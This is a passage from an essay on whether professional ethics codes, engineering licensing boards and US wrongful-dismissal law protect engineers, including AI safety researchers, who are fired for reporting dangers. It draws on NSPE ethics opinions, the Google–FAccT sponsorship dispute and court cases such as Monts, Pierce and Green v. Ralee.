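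The experiment replicated an earlier study of ethical behaviour. Its result gives reason to doubt that people behave better simply because they have read a code. But 168 people may be too few to reveal a small effect, and a single reminder is a weak treatment compared with years of training or with colleagues who take the code seriously. The choices were hypothetical, so nobody risked a job. The study is also eight years old and does not measure how staff at AI labs behave in 2026.

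Even if the result holds for AI staff, someone who has already decided to speak up can still cite the code afterwards to show that she was following her profession's standards. But the experiment offers discouraging evidence on whether the code will lead more people to speak up.

### Google and the FAccT conference

ACM cannot discipline a company, but its conferences choose which companies to accept money from. In 2021, FAccT, the ACM conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, turned down Google's money. Many researchers on the social effects of AI publish at FAccT.

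Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In late 2020, Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw a paper she had co-written on the risks of large language models, or to take the Google employees' names off it. She objected and set conditions for staying. Google announced that it had accepted her resignation, but Gebru said it had fired her. Mitchell, who also co-wrote the paper, criticised how the company had treated Gebru. Google fired Mitchell on 19 February 2021, saying she had broken its security rules by moving confidential documents out of the company.

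Eleven days later, Khari Johnson reported in VentureBeat that FAccT had suspended Google's sponsorship of that year's conference. Michael Ekstrand, who helped run sponsorship, confirmed it. The conference's executive committee, not ACM's Council or ethics committee, made the decision because it judged that having Google as a sponsor would not be in the community's best interests. Nobody had to find that Google or any of its managers had broken the code.

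That made the decision much easier than disciplining someone. A complaint against a Google manager could have taken ACM a year and might have failed for lack of evidence. The committee only had to decide what was good for its own conference, and could act within days. For the same reason, the decision vindicated Gebru and Mitchell less than a finding against the manager would have. It showed that colleagues disapproved of Google's behaviour, but did not establish whose account of the departures was right.

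FAccT denied Google a sponsor's place at one conference. The conference gave up a sum that was trivial for Google, and the company lost some good publicity in a field where it wanted to recruit. Google's researchers could still take part, and that year's proceedings included papers by Google staff as well as the paper that had started the dispute.

Google did not reinstate either woman. It announced changes to how it handled research and sensitive departures on the day it fired Mitchell, before FAccT acted, so the suspension did not cause those changes. Mitchell later joined the AI company Hugging Face, and Gebru founded an independent research institute. The suspension may have made other companies a little more careful, though this would be hard to detect.

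Under its rules for 2027, FAccT rejects papers without review if they violate ACM policies, including the code of ethics. This gives the conference some power over researchers who submit papers, but it would not affect a company that had dismissed one of their colleagues.

ACM as a whole would find it harder to refuse a large company's money than one conference committee did. According to ACM's 2024 minutes, its publications director, Scott Delman, said that the digital library has historically brought in about $23 million a year and that ACM has been signing companies to multi-year publishing licences. He named Google and Microsoft as companies that publish with ACM very actively.

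## NSPE opinions and the state licensing boards

NSPE publishes opinions on what engineers should do in difficult situations, including some in which they lose their jobs. It doesn't investigate dismissals, and it has no procedure like the one IEEE used for Virginia Edgerton. The engineers in the opinions are anonymous, so a favourable opinion doesn't clear anybody's name. Licensed engineers also answer to a state board, which can end their right to practise.

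### How the Board of Ethical Review works

NSPE set up its Board of Ethical Review (BER) in June 1954 because engineers and local branches kept asking how the code applied to particular situations. Its first published case, in 1958, was about a hydroelectric project financed by the World Bank, according to NSPE's *New Ethics Case Studies Published* (2021). The BER has issued more than 650 opinions, or roughly ten a year. NSPE's president appoints the board's seven members, all of whom are licensed engineers.

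The BER considers real or hypothetical cases submitted by NSPE members, other engineers, public officials and members of the public. A dismissed AI researcher could therefore submit her own case without belonging to NSPE or holding a licence. The BER compares the facts with the code and its earlier opinions, then answers questions about what "Engineer A" should have done. It works from the facts it receives, and the published version may leave some of them out. None of the cases below includes the employer's own account.

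NSPE calls the opinions advisory. According to a note printed with the older ones, they are educational and do not judge the ethics of specific individuals. An engineer can tell her employer that NSPE approved of similar conduct by an unnamed person, but not that NSPE has found in her favour. The employer can ignore the opinion without penalty. NSPE also says in *Board of Ethical Review Cases* that the opinions are not legal advice, and that it keeps those from before 1980 only for historical purposes because the code and the law have changed.

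### A right to persist, but no protection

NSPE Case 82-5 concerned an engineer at a large company that did defence work, whose job included reviewing subcontractors' plans. He told his superiors in several memos that one subcontractor's work was deficient and would cause excessive costs and delays. They disagreed, put a critical memo in his file, placed him on three months' probation and warned that they would dismiss him if his performance did not improve. He continued to raise the issue and asked for an ethical review. NSPE's Board of Ethical Review (BER) had to decide whether he was obliged, or at least entitled, to continue his efforts or report his concerns to the proper authority.

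Two earlier opinions reached different conclusions. In 1965 the BER had found that engineers who believed a product was unsafe could refuse to work on it, though they would probably lose their jobs. In 1961 it had found that engineers who disliked a product's redesign had no ethical grounds to challenge it, because the redesign put nobody's safety at risk and was a commercial decision for management.

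The defence engineer alleged waste rather than danger. The BER thought the code still covered his complaint, because it also protects public "welfare", which defence spending affects. The BER concluded that he had no obligation to pursue the complaint further, but had "an ethical right to do so as a matter of personal conscience". It warned that an engineer who blows the whistle "may well have to pay the price of loss of employment".

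A right to do something usually means that other people must not punish you for doing it, but the BER did not mention any such duty for the employer. Nobody had asked it whether the probation was ethical. The engineer's right meant only that NSPE would not blame him, whether he continued or stopped.

The BER took a stricter view when the public was in danger. In NSPE's *City Engineer* (1988), an engineer warned the city administrator that the sewage works could not handle waste from local food factories in the rainy season. He ordered her to discuss the problem only with him. When she raised it privately with other city officials, he took away her responsibility for the sewage system and put her on probation. That winter, heavy storms filled the sewage ponds, and the city had to either release waste into the river or let the ponds overflow. State law required a report to the water pollution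 authority, but she did not make one.

The BER found that she had not done enough. It held that an engineer must report risks to public safety to the proper authorities, who in this case were probably state officials rather than city ones. She should have gone to them once she was reasonably certain that the city would not act and judged that a danger was probable. The BER again acknowledged that whistleblowers often lose their jobs, but thought that deciding otherwise would fail the profession.

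Under the code, an engineer therefore has less choice when the danger is greater, but no more protection. If an AI researcher's failed test shows a probable danger to the public, she must report it outside the company once her managers have clearly refused to act. If the test shows only that the company is wasting money, she may choose whether to report it. In either case, the BER cannot stop her employer from firing her.

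### A confidential report on an unsafe building

NSPE's *Duty To Report Safety Violations* (1989), Case 89-7, involves a client rather than an employer. The owner of an occupied 60-year-old apartment building hired an engineer to check its structure before a sale, under an agreement that made the report confidential. The engineer found the structure sound, but the owner confided that the electrical and mechanical systems violated the applicable codes. The owner was selling the building "as is" and would not repair anything.

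The engineer was not an electrical or mechanical specialist, but he realised that the defects could injure the occupants and told the owner so. He mentioned the conversation briefly in his confidential report and told nobody else. The BER concluded that it was unethical for him not to inform the public authorities.

To reach this answer, the BER had to reconcile the two confidentiality clauses in NSPE's code, only one of which has an exception for disclosures that the law or the code requires. The BER reasoned that no clause should be read in isolation, so it read the clause with the exception together with the duty to notify an appropriate authority of a danger. Because that duty meant the code required disclosure, the exception applied. The BER added that the word "paramount" settles which obligation comes first.

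This is NSPE's best answer to a company lawyer who quotes the stricter clause against an engineer. However, the BER addressed only the ethics and did not consider whether the owner could have sued the engineer for breaking their agreement. It also admitted that its earlier opinions had never made clear which parts of the code release an engineer from confidentiality.

In a later case, the BER approved of an engineer who did not publicly report a possible defect in a bridge. He was inspecting the pavement of the bridge, where a police officer had recently died after his car went through the side wall. The engineer noticed what looked like an older defect in the wall and told his client, who told the public agency that owned the bridge. After the agency contacted the client again, the client asked him to leave the defect out of his final report. He agreed but kept it in his notes. The BER thought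 this was ethical because he had only looked at the wall and apparently had no expertise in structures. In its view, he still had to follow up and see that the agency dealt with the problem, but going to another authority before then would have been an overreaction.

The main difference between the two cases is the quality of the evidence. The apartment building's owner admitted to violations of written codes, whereas the bridge engineer was guessing. A failed safety test on an AI model would usually fall somewhere between them, so the researcher could cite the apartment case and her employer could cite the bridge case. The test is much better evidence than the bridge engineer's glance at a wall, but the company may dispute what it means, and the researcher may have no equivalent of an electrical code to show that the result is unacceptable.

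### Fired over boiler valves

In *Public Health and Safety* (NSPE, 2019), Case 18-5, the BER finally considered the ethics of a dismissal. Engineer A had worked for many years in quality control at a boiler manufacturer. When the company changed to a cheaper foreign supplier of valves and electric switches, his tests showed that the new parts were inferior and could be unsafe. He rejected the first shipment, but his supervisor overruled him. When he took his concerns to senior management, the supervisor abruptly fired him for insubordination. He then reported the danger to a federal agency.

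The BER found that he was justified in contacting the agency and that the supervisor acted unethically in firing him.

On the report, it reasoned that he had made a good-faith effort to solve the problem inside the company by going to his supervisor and then to higher management. He did not have to prove that the valves were dangerous, because he "reasonably viewed" them as a serious safety concern. Both points would help an AI researcher whose managers dispute her interpretation of a test.

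The BER gives almost no argument for its finding about the dismissal. Its discussion treats the firing only as a reason why the engineer was right to contact the agency, and does not identify a clause that the supervisor broke. NSPE's code forbids engineers to injure another engineer's employment "maliciously or falsely", but the BER did not list this among the clauses it considered. Perhaps it thought the answer was obvious. A supervisor defending himself would say that he honestly believed the valves were safe and that his subordinate had refused to accept a decision, and the BER does not really answer that defense.

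The supervisor was also a licensed engineer, which made it easier to judge him by an engineering code. In another opinion, NSPE considered an engineer at a firm that designed and built facilities for coal mines, where managers without engineering degrees had been changing structural designs without his knowledge. The BER found the firm's practices troubling but addressed its conclusion only to the engineer, who had to raise the matter inside the company and, if that failed, go to public officials. Like the managers at that firm, many managers at AI companies can overrule a technical judgment and have no connection to NSPE.

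### The BER on artificial intelligence

NSPE (2025) announced five new opinions that September, including one on AI. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, Case 24-2, an environmental engineer's mentor, who used to check the engineer's drafts, had retired. The engineer used AI software to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and draw up plans for changes to the site. The report was good because the engineer had checked it thoroughly, but the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local rules required.

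The BER did not object to the tools themselves. It criticised the engineer for putting the client's private information into the software without permission, leaving out technical citations and reviewing the plans too superficially. It compared the software to an engineering intern, whose work a licensed engineer must direct and question before accepting. The opinion is inconsistent on whether the engineer should have told the client about the AI. In its discussion, the BER found that the code's rule on giving credit warranted disclosure, but it concluded that the engineer had no obligation to disclose unless the contract required it.

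All of this is about engineers who use AI in their own work. An earlier opinion on driverless vehicles, Case 16-5, is closer to the situation of an AI safety researcher. It concerns an engineer on a risk assessment team that was debating whether a car facing an unavoidable crash should put its passengers first or minimise the harm to everyone involved. But the team was still discussing the question, and nobody had overruled the engineer. The BER does not seem to have published an opinion on someone who reports a dangerous AI system and loses their job. It accepts hypothetical cases from anyone, so a researcher or another society could ask it for such an opinion.

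### How a state board punishes an engineer

NSPE members promise to follow the society's code, but a state licensing board's rules of professional conduct bind its licensees by law. The code and the rules often have similar wording. An engineer who breaks a board's rule can lose their licence.

A case usually begins with a complaint, which can sometimes be anonymous. In NSPE's *Duty To Report Violation*, the BER found it ethical to report another engineer anonymously if the state board accepts such complaints. It thought a signed complaint was better because the accused can see who is making the charge and why, and a witness may strengthen the case.

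Many of the leading AI companies are based in California, where section 6775 of the Business and Professions Code allows the state's board to investigate any engineer it has licensed, on a complaint or on its own initiative. By majority vote, the board can publicly reprove the engineer, suspend the licence for up to two years or revoke it, but only on grounds listed in the statute. The first ground in the 2023 text is a conviction for a crime substantially related to an engineer's work.

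The board's full name is the Board for Professional Engineers, Land Surveyors, and Geologists (BPELSG). It issues citations for less serious violations, often with a fine. For serious ones, it files an accusation, a legal document listing the charges. The engineer can contest the charges before an administrative law judge or agree to a settlement. The board then adopts a final decision, which anyone can obtain. In recent years, these cases have taken an average of about 600 to 870 days from the opening of the investigation to the final decision.

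Settlements are common in Texas too. At the November meeting of the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors (*Regular Quarterly Board Meeting*, 2025), members approved two agreed orders, two informal reprimands and four consent orders. They identified the people reprimanded informally only by case number.

### What the boards penalise

California's board completed 449 investigations in the year to June 2026, according to BPELSG's *Bulletin* (2026). It closed 269 (60 per cent) without a citation or formal discipline, some because it found no violation and others after a warning or mediation. It referred 163 for a citation and 17 for formal discipline.

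The board breaks down its annual totals by outcome, not by offence. But it also lists the sections of law behind each citation, which allows a rough count by type. BPELSG's *Bulletin* (2025) lists 52 citations from the first half of 2025:

| Who received the citation, and under which law | Citations |
|---|---|
| Unlicensed people, for practising or offering services without a licence | 11 |
| Licensees, under surveying law only | 24 |
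| Licensees, wholly or partly under engineering law | 16 |
| Licensees, under geology law | 1 |

Eight of the 16 engineering citations involved the rule that engineers must have a written contract with clients. Three involved negligence or incompetence. The board also made 15 formal decisions in those six months. It revoked three licences outright, accepted the surrender of another and publicly reproved one licensee. In the other ten cases, it suspended the revocation and put the licensee on probation.

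These were mostly offences against clients or the licensing system, and probably none involved retaliation by an employer. Discipline in New York appears to follow a similar pattern. *Engineering Ethics in Practice*, a review by PDH-Pro, which sells courses to engineers, found that the most common violations there between 2016 and 2025 were failures in documentation and in certifying plans.

### When the manager has no licence

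State boards act against people without licences. Such cases made up 35 per cent of the 164 that the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors handled in the 2025 financial year. California fined unlicensed people between $50 and $15,000 in the first half of 2025. One of the consent orders in Texas was against a company.

The boards' power over unlicensed people exists to stop them from doing engineering work that requires a licence. Firing an employee is not engineering work, so an unlicensed manager who dismisses an engineer for reporting a danger has not practised engineering without a licence, though the manager may have broken an employment law. California's disciplinary section covers only licensed engineers, so the board there could not use it against the manager or the company.

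An engineer can complain to a state board about a licensed manager. The engineer in the boiler case could have filed a complaint about the supervisor who fired him and attached the BER's opinion. In California, he would have had to show that the firing fell under one of the grounds in the statute. A complaint about the valves might have had a better chance, because a supervisor who knowingly accepts unsafe parts could be guilty of negligence.

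Even if the board had revoked the supervisor's licence, it could not have ordered the company to rehire Engineer A or pay his lost wages. The supervisor might not have needed a licence to keep his job.

A board's rules could still help an engineer indirectly if they require her to report dangers. If she is licensed, she can tell her employer that staying silent would put her licence at risk, but few people at AI labs have a licence. A judge in a wrongful-dismissal case may also take a state's rule more seriously than a society's code.

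### The industrial exemption

Most states let a company employ unlicensed engineers to work on its own products. California's exemption covers the engineering work of manufacturers, research and development companies and other industrial corporations, except in civil engineering. An AI lab that designs and trains its own models would have a strong claim to the exemption if someone argued that training a model is engineering in the legal sense.

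The exemption exists for a sensible reason. Someone who hires an engineer to design a house usually can't judge the engineer's competence, so the state does it for them. A manufacturer can judge its own staff, and customers can sue it if the product injures them. The state therefore relies on the company's responsibility for its product instead of examining each employee.

This works less well when managers dismiss an engineer's warning, because the company can sell the product without any employee holding an independent licence. The managers can give the work to someone more agreeable. NSPE has long wanted states to phase out the exemption. That would put many engineers in traditional industries under the boards' authority, but it would not obviously cover AI researchers, because the states have never had a working system for licensing people who write software.

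### The exam that 81 people took

In 1998, Texas became the first state to license software engineers. At first, experienced people could qualify without an exam. Texas closed that route in 2006, and candidates then had to take an exam in another branch of engineering. In 2007, NSPE, the Texas board and two parts of IEEE began working with the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which writes the licensing exams, to promote licences for software engineers. The software engineering exam was ready in 2013.

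NCEES reported that only 81 candidates had taken the software exam in its first five years, and only 19 had registered for April 2018. NCEES reviews any exam that attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates twice in a row. In February 2018, its directors decided to end the software exam after the April 2019 sitting.

Other small branches of engineering had more exam takers. According to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018), 15 people took the software exam for the first time in April 2017, compared with 37 in agricultural and biological engineering and 317 in chemical engineering. Tim Miller, who ran exam services at NCEES, said that few software graduates were taking even the general exam that comes first, and that it was hard to get people to take the later exam if state boards weren't regulating the profession.

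Few software engineers sought licences because they didn't need them. No state made licensing compulsory on any scale, so there is little evidence on whether it would have made software safer. The boards had little reason to regulate a profession with so few licensees, and the lack of regulation gave engineers little reason to become licensed.

### The argument over licensing software engineers

ACM did not join the group that promoted the exam. In 1999 its Council had publicly opposed licensing software engineers, arguing that it was premature and would do little to make software better or more reliable. Opponents within ACM argued that the field had no settled body of knowledge to examine, and that the general engineering exam tested subjects most programmers never use. They also worried that a licence would give the public more confidence in software than the exam could justify.

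Aaron Collins, an engineering dean at Mercer University and a member of IEEE-USA's licensing committee, argued for licensing software engineers. He said that software had become critical to modern systems and was arguably their most complex safety component, so the people who build it should demonstrate their competence and their commitment to public safety. He thought a licence was the most appropriate way to do so. But he accepted part of ACM's objection, that many competent software engineers were not prepared for the general exam. He recommended that those who could pass the computer engineering exam take it instead.

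That exam would be a poor test of an AI researcher. The topics Collins lists include operating systems, processor design, networks and computer security, but not training AI models or testing whether they are dangerous. ACM's point about unsettled knowledge applies even more strongly to AI than it did to ordinary software in 1999, because methods for testing models change so quickly that an exam could be out of date by the time it was given.

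Collins's point about safety is also stronger now because the models can do more harm. Besides requiring an exam, licensing would let a board suspend someone who falsified a safety test, even if experts disagreed about which tests were best.

In 2021, NSPE called for licensed professional engineers "or duly certified individuals" to take part in developing AI. "Duly certified individuals" leaves room for a new qualification that would suit AI researchers better than the existing exams. NSPE made the request in comments to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that develops technical standards but does not license engineers.

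The state boards have so far focused more on how AI affects the people they already license. The Texas board's *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) answered many questions from engineers and surveyors about using AI software. Like the BER's opinion on the groundwater report, it guides licensees who use AI and leaves oversight of the software's developers to their employers.

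A licence for AI engineers would give a researcher the same leverage that a professional engineer has when refusing to seal plans, but only if the law also required a licensed person to approve a model before its release. Without that requirement, the company could replace her as easily as it can now. The licence would also give the company a new way to threaten her, because it could complain to the licensing board that she had disclosed confidential information.

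## David Monts and whether a code makes a dismissal unlawful

David Monts was a licensed electrical engineer, which gave him a legal status that most AI researchers lack. In January 1991 the University of New Orleans (UNO), a public university, hired him for the department that built and renovated its buildings. He had no contract and no civil service protection, which made him an at-will employee.

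The fullest account of Monts's time there is Unger's *Judges Versus Engineers* (2003), which takes Monts's side. The department's director, Frank Schambach, had no technical background. He sometimes underestimated a job's cost, then ordered savings when it threatened to go over budget. Monts objected when this meant removing fire alarms from plans for new offices, leaving out emergency exit lights and giving a circuit too little overload protection. Unger writes that these changes broke state building codes. Monts's colleagues and his immediate supervisor, the architect John Parnon, agreed with him, but Schambach ignored them.

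Monts then took the problems to the university's law firm. On 15 July 1996, shortly before he was due to talk to the lawyers again, UNO put him on leave and told him his job would end in a month. The dismissal letter accused him of disrupting meetings and having a negative attitude. His employment record contained eight commendations and no earlier complaints.

Parnon had signed that letter. After leaving UNO, he prepared a statement saying that his superiors had ordered him to fire Monts, whom he had encouraged to speak up. He explained that he had said little in his earlier testimony because he was afraid for his job and close to a promotion. But he declined to sign the statement because he feared the university would attack his reputation.

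### What the courts decided

Monts sued the university and three of its administrators. He made eight claims, including breach of contract, retaliation under Louisiana's whistleblower statute, dismissal against public policy and violation of his right to free speech. Like the BART engineers, he could bring a constitutional claim because his employer was a public body.

The trial judge gave the university summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the important facts are not really in dispute and the law favours one side. He first granted it in May 2000, but the case came back because of errors in the form of the judgment. He granted it again in April 2001, two months before the date he had set for a new hearing.

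According to Unger, the judge found no evidence that UNO had dismissed Monts for going to the lawyers. The administrators testified that they did not know about those meetings. Yet one of them had received the law firm's bills for interviewing Monts, and a colleague swore he overheard Schambach angrily telling someone on the telephone that Monts had gone to see an attorney. This looks like a conflict that a jury should settle. The judge also held that Louisiana has no public-policy exception, so Monts would have lost that claim even if he had proved why UNO fired him.

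Monts did not challenge this second point. The Louisiana Court of Appeal's *David A. Monts versus Board of Supervisors of Louisiana State University* records that he abandoned all his claims except those about free speech, so no higher court considered whether an engineer's professional duties limit an employer's right to dismiss him.

The appeal judges ruled unanimously against him in February 2002. The Constitution protects a public employee's speech only if it concerns a matter of public interest, which judges decide from its content, form and context. On content, they said his complaints were about "wire size, plumbing, and leveling issues and the like" and doubted that these were code violations. On form and context, they noted that he had kept his complaints inside his department, apart from the meetings with the lawyers, and had not gone to other university officials or to the State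 Board of Ethics. They concluded that he had spoken as a disgruntled employee.

Some of the evidence helped the university's case. Monts had relied on four examples of protected speech. One was copying salary figures from a public budget for his colleagues, and another was partly about a manager's abusive behaviour. But the opinion mentions fire and safety codes only in general terms and leaves out the missing alarms and exit lights. Unger reports that the judges copied their description of the defects word for word from the university's brief, and that Monts had never complained about plumbing. The judges cited no expert who thought the defects minor.

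Unger's other objection matters more for engineers in general. Professional bodies usually advise engineers to try to solve a problem inside the organisation first, but the judges used the fact that Monts did so as a reason to deny him protection. Ivor van Heerden, a scientist at Louisiana State University, another public university in the state, got further by going public. He blamed shoddy levee work for the flooding after Hurricane Katrina, and in 2011 a federal judge rejected the university's argument that he had been speaking as its employee, as Claims Journal (2011) reported. The different route may not explain the different result, because the levees affected the public much more obviously than wiring in a campus office.

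The Louisiana Supreme Court refused to hear Monts's case in May 2002. The U.S. Supreme Court also declined, in a one-line order (*Monts v. Board of Supervisors of Louisiana State University*, 2002). Monts had spent more than $140,000 on the lawsuit, and the university then asked him for about $5,000 towards its costs.

### A hundred dollars and a late brief

The Louisiana Engineering Society, NSPE's state affiliate, endorsed Monts's case about two years before he lost his appeal. It gave him $100, less than 0.1 per cent of what he eventually spent. It also asked NSPE to provide money, legal help and an amicus brief.

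NSPE filed a brief only after the appeal judges had ruled, when its general counsel, Arthur Schwartz, wrote to support Monts's request for a hearing in the Louisiana Supreme Court. Unger thought the brief excellent, and contrasted NSPE with IEEE, which by then had stopped supporting engineers in such disputes. But Monts had already dropped his public-policy claim, so a hearing would probably not have produced a ruling on whether engineers' duties limit an employer's right to dismiss them. NSPE could have argued that point more usefully in the trial court or at the start of the appeal.

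Monts may also have asked IEEE for help. Its hotline opened in the month his job ended, and he closely fits Unger's description of the unnamed caller dismissed over emergency exit lights. In September 2002 IEEE's Society on Social Implications of Technology voted to give Monts the public-interest award that Edgerton, Castro and the BART engineers had received.

### What counts as public policy

Monts might have done better in a state that recognises the public-policy exception. Abney's law review article *Preventing the Professional's Impossible Choice* describes a South Carolina building official named Donevant, who stopped construction work that had no permit. The town that employed her dismissed her, and in 2018 the state's supreme court held that the dismissal violated public policy.

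Donevant was enforcing a building code that a state agency had adopted under a statute in which the legislature declared safe construction to be state policy. She could also have lost her licence for failing to act. Her claim rested entirely on state law. By contrast, an engineer who relies on the IEEE or ACM code has to persuade a court to accept rules that a private society wrote for its own members.

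States disagree about whether a professional code can make a dismissal unlawful. Kentucky, Wisconsin and California require a basis in a constitution or statute, while judges in New Jersey, Missouri and Colorado have said that a code may sometimes be enough. A judge usually decides this question, so an employee who cites the wrong kind of rule can lose before a jury hears why her employer dismissed her.

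### New Jersey leaves room for some codes

The leading case on professional codes is the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980). Grace Pierce was the only medical doctor on a team developing a liquid drug for diarrhoea in infants, children and elderly people. The formula contained saccharin, a sweetener that some scientists suspected was harmful. At first the whole team agreed that the formula was unsuitable for the United States, and a version with less saccharin might have been ready in about three months. The others then decided to continue with the original formula, apparently on the instructions of the marketing division.

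Pierce refused, believing the work would violate her Hippocratic oath. Her supervisor took her off the project, and she resigned because she thought he was demoting her. She sued, and the judges assumed for the sake of argument that the company had ended her employment over the drug.

The judges created a public-policy exception for New Jersey and included professional codes among its possible sources, but only "in certain instances". An employee must identify a "clear mandate of public policy". A code that serves only the profession's own interests would not qualify, and neither would an employee's personal morals. The judges also held that an employee could sue her employer for breaching an implied promise not to dismiss her for refusing to violate such a mandate. IEEE's lawyers in the BART case had needed this kind of promise by the employer but had worded theirs as a promise by the engineer.

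Pierce still lost. She had called saccharin controversial and did not try to prove it was dangerous. The company could not test the drug on people without permission from the FDA, which it had not yet requested, so her continued work could not have harmed a patient. The judges thought the oath was too general to forbid research at that stage. They feared "chaos" if one doctor's conscience could decide whether a project continued.

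Justice Pashman accepted the new rule but dissented because he thought Pierce should have had a trial under it. He pointed to detailed codes on medical experiments, including the Declaration of Helsinki and the American Medical Association's guidelines, which tell doctors when a risk to patients is unacceptable. The majority answered that she had not relied on any of them. His objection has some merit, because she could hardly have known which codes to cite before the rule existed.

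An AI researcher would face much the same difficulty if her managers accepted her test results but disagreed about what they meant. To avoid losing as Pierce did, she would need evidence of a real danger and a specific rule against what the company was doing. She would have one advantage over Pierce if the company could release the model without a regulator's permission, because no outside body would review the model before it reached the public.

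The New Jersey Legislature's *P.L. 1997, Chapter 98* (1997) later extended the state's whistleblower statute to health workers who report patient care that violates "any professional code of ethics". The judges read this wording narrowly in the New Jersey Supreme Court's *James Hitesman v. Bridgeway, Inc* (2014), so it protects nurses less than it seems to.

James Hitesman supervised nurses at a nursing home. In January 2008 he complained to managers and then to three public agencies about the number of patients with respiratory and stomach illnesses. He also gave a television station records that still contained some identifying details. The nursing home dismissed him for contacting the media and disclosing the records. A jury found the nursing home liable but awarded him nothing, and an appeals court overturned the verdict.

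Hitesman had relied on the American Nurses Association's code. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that to support such a claim, a code must govern the employer and distinguish acceptable from unacceptable patient care. The nurses' code set no standard for how a nursing home should control infection, so it could not support his claim.

An engineer who cited IEEE's code would be in a similar position. The code requires her to disclose dangers, but does not set out how a company should test a model or which results should stop a release. ACM's clause on machine learning is closer to what the judges wanted, because it covers when to reassess a system and when not to deploy it. But it binds only ACM's members, and a company cannot be a member. The 1997 amendment also covers only health care, but another part of the same statute protects any employee who objects to a practice she reasonably believes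 is incompatible with a clear mandate of public policy on health, safety or welfare. An engineer in New Jersey could use that part, but under the ruling in Hitesman's case she would still have to identify a rule that applies to what her employer did.

### Colorado and the accountant

Diana Mariani, a certified public accountant, had a stronger code to cite. She worked for the health insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Colorado, and told her supervisors about accounting practices she considered improper. One was a fee reduction that made a related company look profitable. Her supervisor later told her to find benefits in a proposed merger with two other insurers, both of which she believed were insolvent. She found none, and testified that he had threatened to fire her if she could not produce any. The company dismissed her in February 1991, saying it was reorganising the department.

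Her code was a set of rules from Colorado's State Board of Accountancy. Rule 7.3 forbade accountants to "knowingly misrepresent facts" or to subordinate their judgment to others. The legislature had created the board, told it to make such rules and declared that high standards in accounting served the public. An accountant who broke the rules could face discipline.

In *Rocky Mount. Hosp. & Med. Serv. v. Mariani* (1996), the Colorado Supreme Court held that a professional ethics code may be a source of public policy if it serves the public rather than the profession, concerns more than technical matters and gives a clear instruction. A court must also weigh the public's interest in the code against the employer's need to make legitimate business decisions. The court ordered a new trial, so Mariani still had to prove her case to a jury.

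An engineer could quote what the judges wrote about professional codes in general. But the rule they applied had the state's authority behind it, so they did not have to decide whether a private society's code would have been enough. IEEE's clause on disclosing dangers clearly serves the public, but it may be too broad to give an employer fair notice of what an engineer must do.

Even a state law can be too vague to make a dismissal unlawful. In 1978 a Colorado appeal court rejected a claim by a nurse who refused to cut her staff's overtime because she feared for patients. She relied on a statute under which a nurse could lose her licence for acting against patients' safety, but the judges thought it too general.

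Colorado's rule also protects an employee who refuses to do something wrong more clearly than one who only reports it. Mariani had refused to invent benefits for the merger, so the Colorado Supreme Court did not decide whether objecting alone would have been enough. A researcher who did her own work but warned against releasing a model might not be protected.

A private code can also gain legal force when a state body adopts it. South Carolina's accountancy board has adopted the ethical standards of the accountants' professional institute, and can fine accountants or revoke their licences for violating them. Abney argues that the state's courts should therefore treat those standards as public policy, though they had not yet done so when he wrote. A legislature or licensing board could adopt an engineering society's code in the same way, but this would help AI staff only if the adopted rules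 applied to people without licences.

### California's rule

Many AI labs are in California, whose judges are much stricter about professional codes. In 1959 a California appeal court let an employee sue over a dismissal that violated public policy, and the state's supreme court built on that ruling in 1980. For some years afterwards it was unclear whether the policy had to come from a statute or constitution. According to KMM's *Employment Termination* (1992), a law firm article, the state's supreme court settled the question that year in *Gantt v. Sentry Insurance*.

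Vincent Gantt's employer had retaliated against him for supporting a colleague's complaint of sexual harassment. The judges allowed his claim but held that public policy must be "tethered to" a specific provision of a constitution or statute. They listed four kinds of case, in which an employee:

- refuses to violate a statute;
- performs a duty that a statute imposes;
- exercises a constitutional or statutory right; or
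- reports a violation of a statute for the public's benefit.

The policy must also affect society at large, be fundamental and substantial, and exist at the time of the dismissal. The judges wanted to leave policy to the legislature and to give employers fair notice of which dismissals could lead to a lawsuit.

Six years later, the California Supreme Court extended the rule to some regulations in *Green v. Ralee Engineering Co.* (1998). Richard Green inspected aircraft parts for a company that supplied Boeing. He alleged that the company was shipping parts that had failed inspection, and he complained to his managers and the company's president over two years. In March 1991 the company closed its night shift and dismissed him, but kept some less experienced inspectors from the same shift.

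No statute expressly forbade what Green described. But Congress had told the Federal Aviation Administration to set safety standards for aircraft, and the agency had issued regulations on inspecting parts. The judges held, by five votes to two, that regulations can be a source of public policy if a statute authorises them and they serve its purpose. Green could therefore continue his lawsuit.

Several of the judges' other conclusions would help an engineer in his position. Green's claim survived even though he had complained only inside the company, which had defeated Monts's claim. Green needed only a reasonable suspicion that his employer had broken the law, not proof. He also did not have to quote the regulations to his managers, because telling them that defective parts were going into passenger aircraft gave them enough warning that public safety was at stake.

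The California Supreme Court also ruled out the most promising argument for relying on a private code. In a 1994 case about a company lawyer, it had said that an employee could sue if dismissed for following an ethical duty in a "professional rule or statute". An engineer might have argued that IEEE's code was a professional rule. In Green's case, the court explained that it had meant the State Bar's rules, which a statute authorised and which bound every attorney in California. The IEEE and ACM codes have no statutory authority.

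A California appeal court still applied the rule in 2015, to a refusal to violate a statute or regulation, in *Nosal-Tabor v. Sharp Chula Vista Medical Center*, a ruling excerpted by the legal research service Alexi. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, still cites Green's case to employers as the law on regulations.

### A researcher with a code, and one with a statute

Suppose a California lab dismisses a researcher who objected to releasing a model that had failed a safety test. She belongs to IEEE and ACM and can show that both societies' codes required her to report the danger. No statute or regulation covers the test or the release.

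The company asks for judgment without a trial. It can concede, for the sake of argument, that the model is dangerous and that it dismissed the employee for saying so. The judge then asks which constitutional provision, statute or regulation the dismissal went against. She can cite only the codes, so she loses the public-policy claim. An amicus brief from IEEE or ACM would not save the claim, however well it explained an engineer's duty, because she would still have no law to cite.

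A dismissed AI employee might also argue that the company broke its own published safety policy. A California court rejected a similar argument from a brewing company employee in 1994, holding that employees cannot use this kind of lawsuit to enforce an employer's internal policies. Her position would change if a statute required the company to follow its policy.

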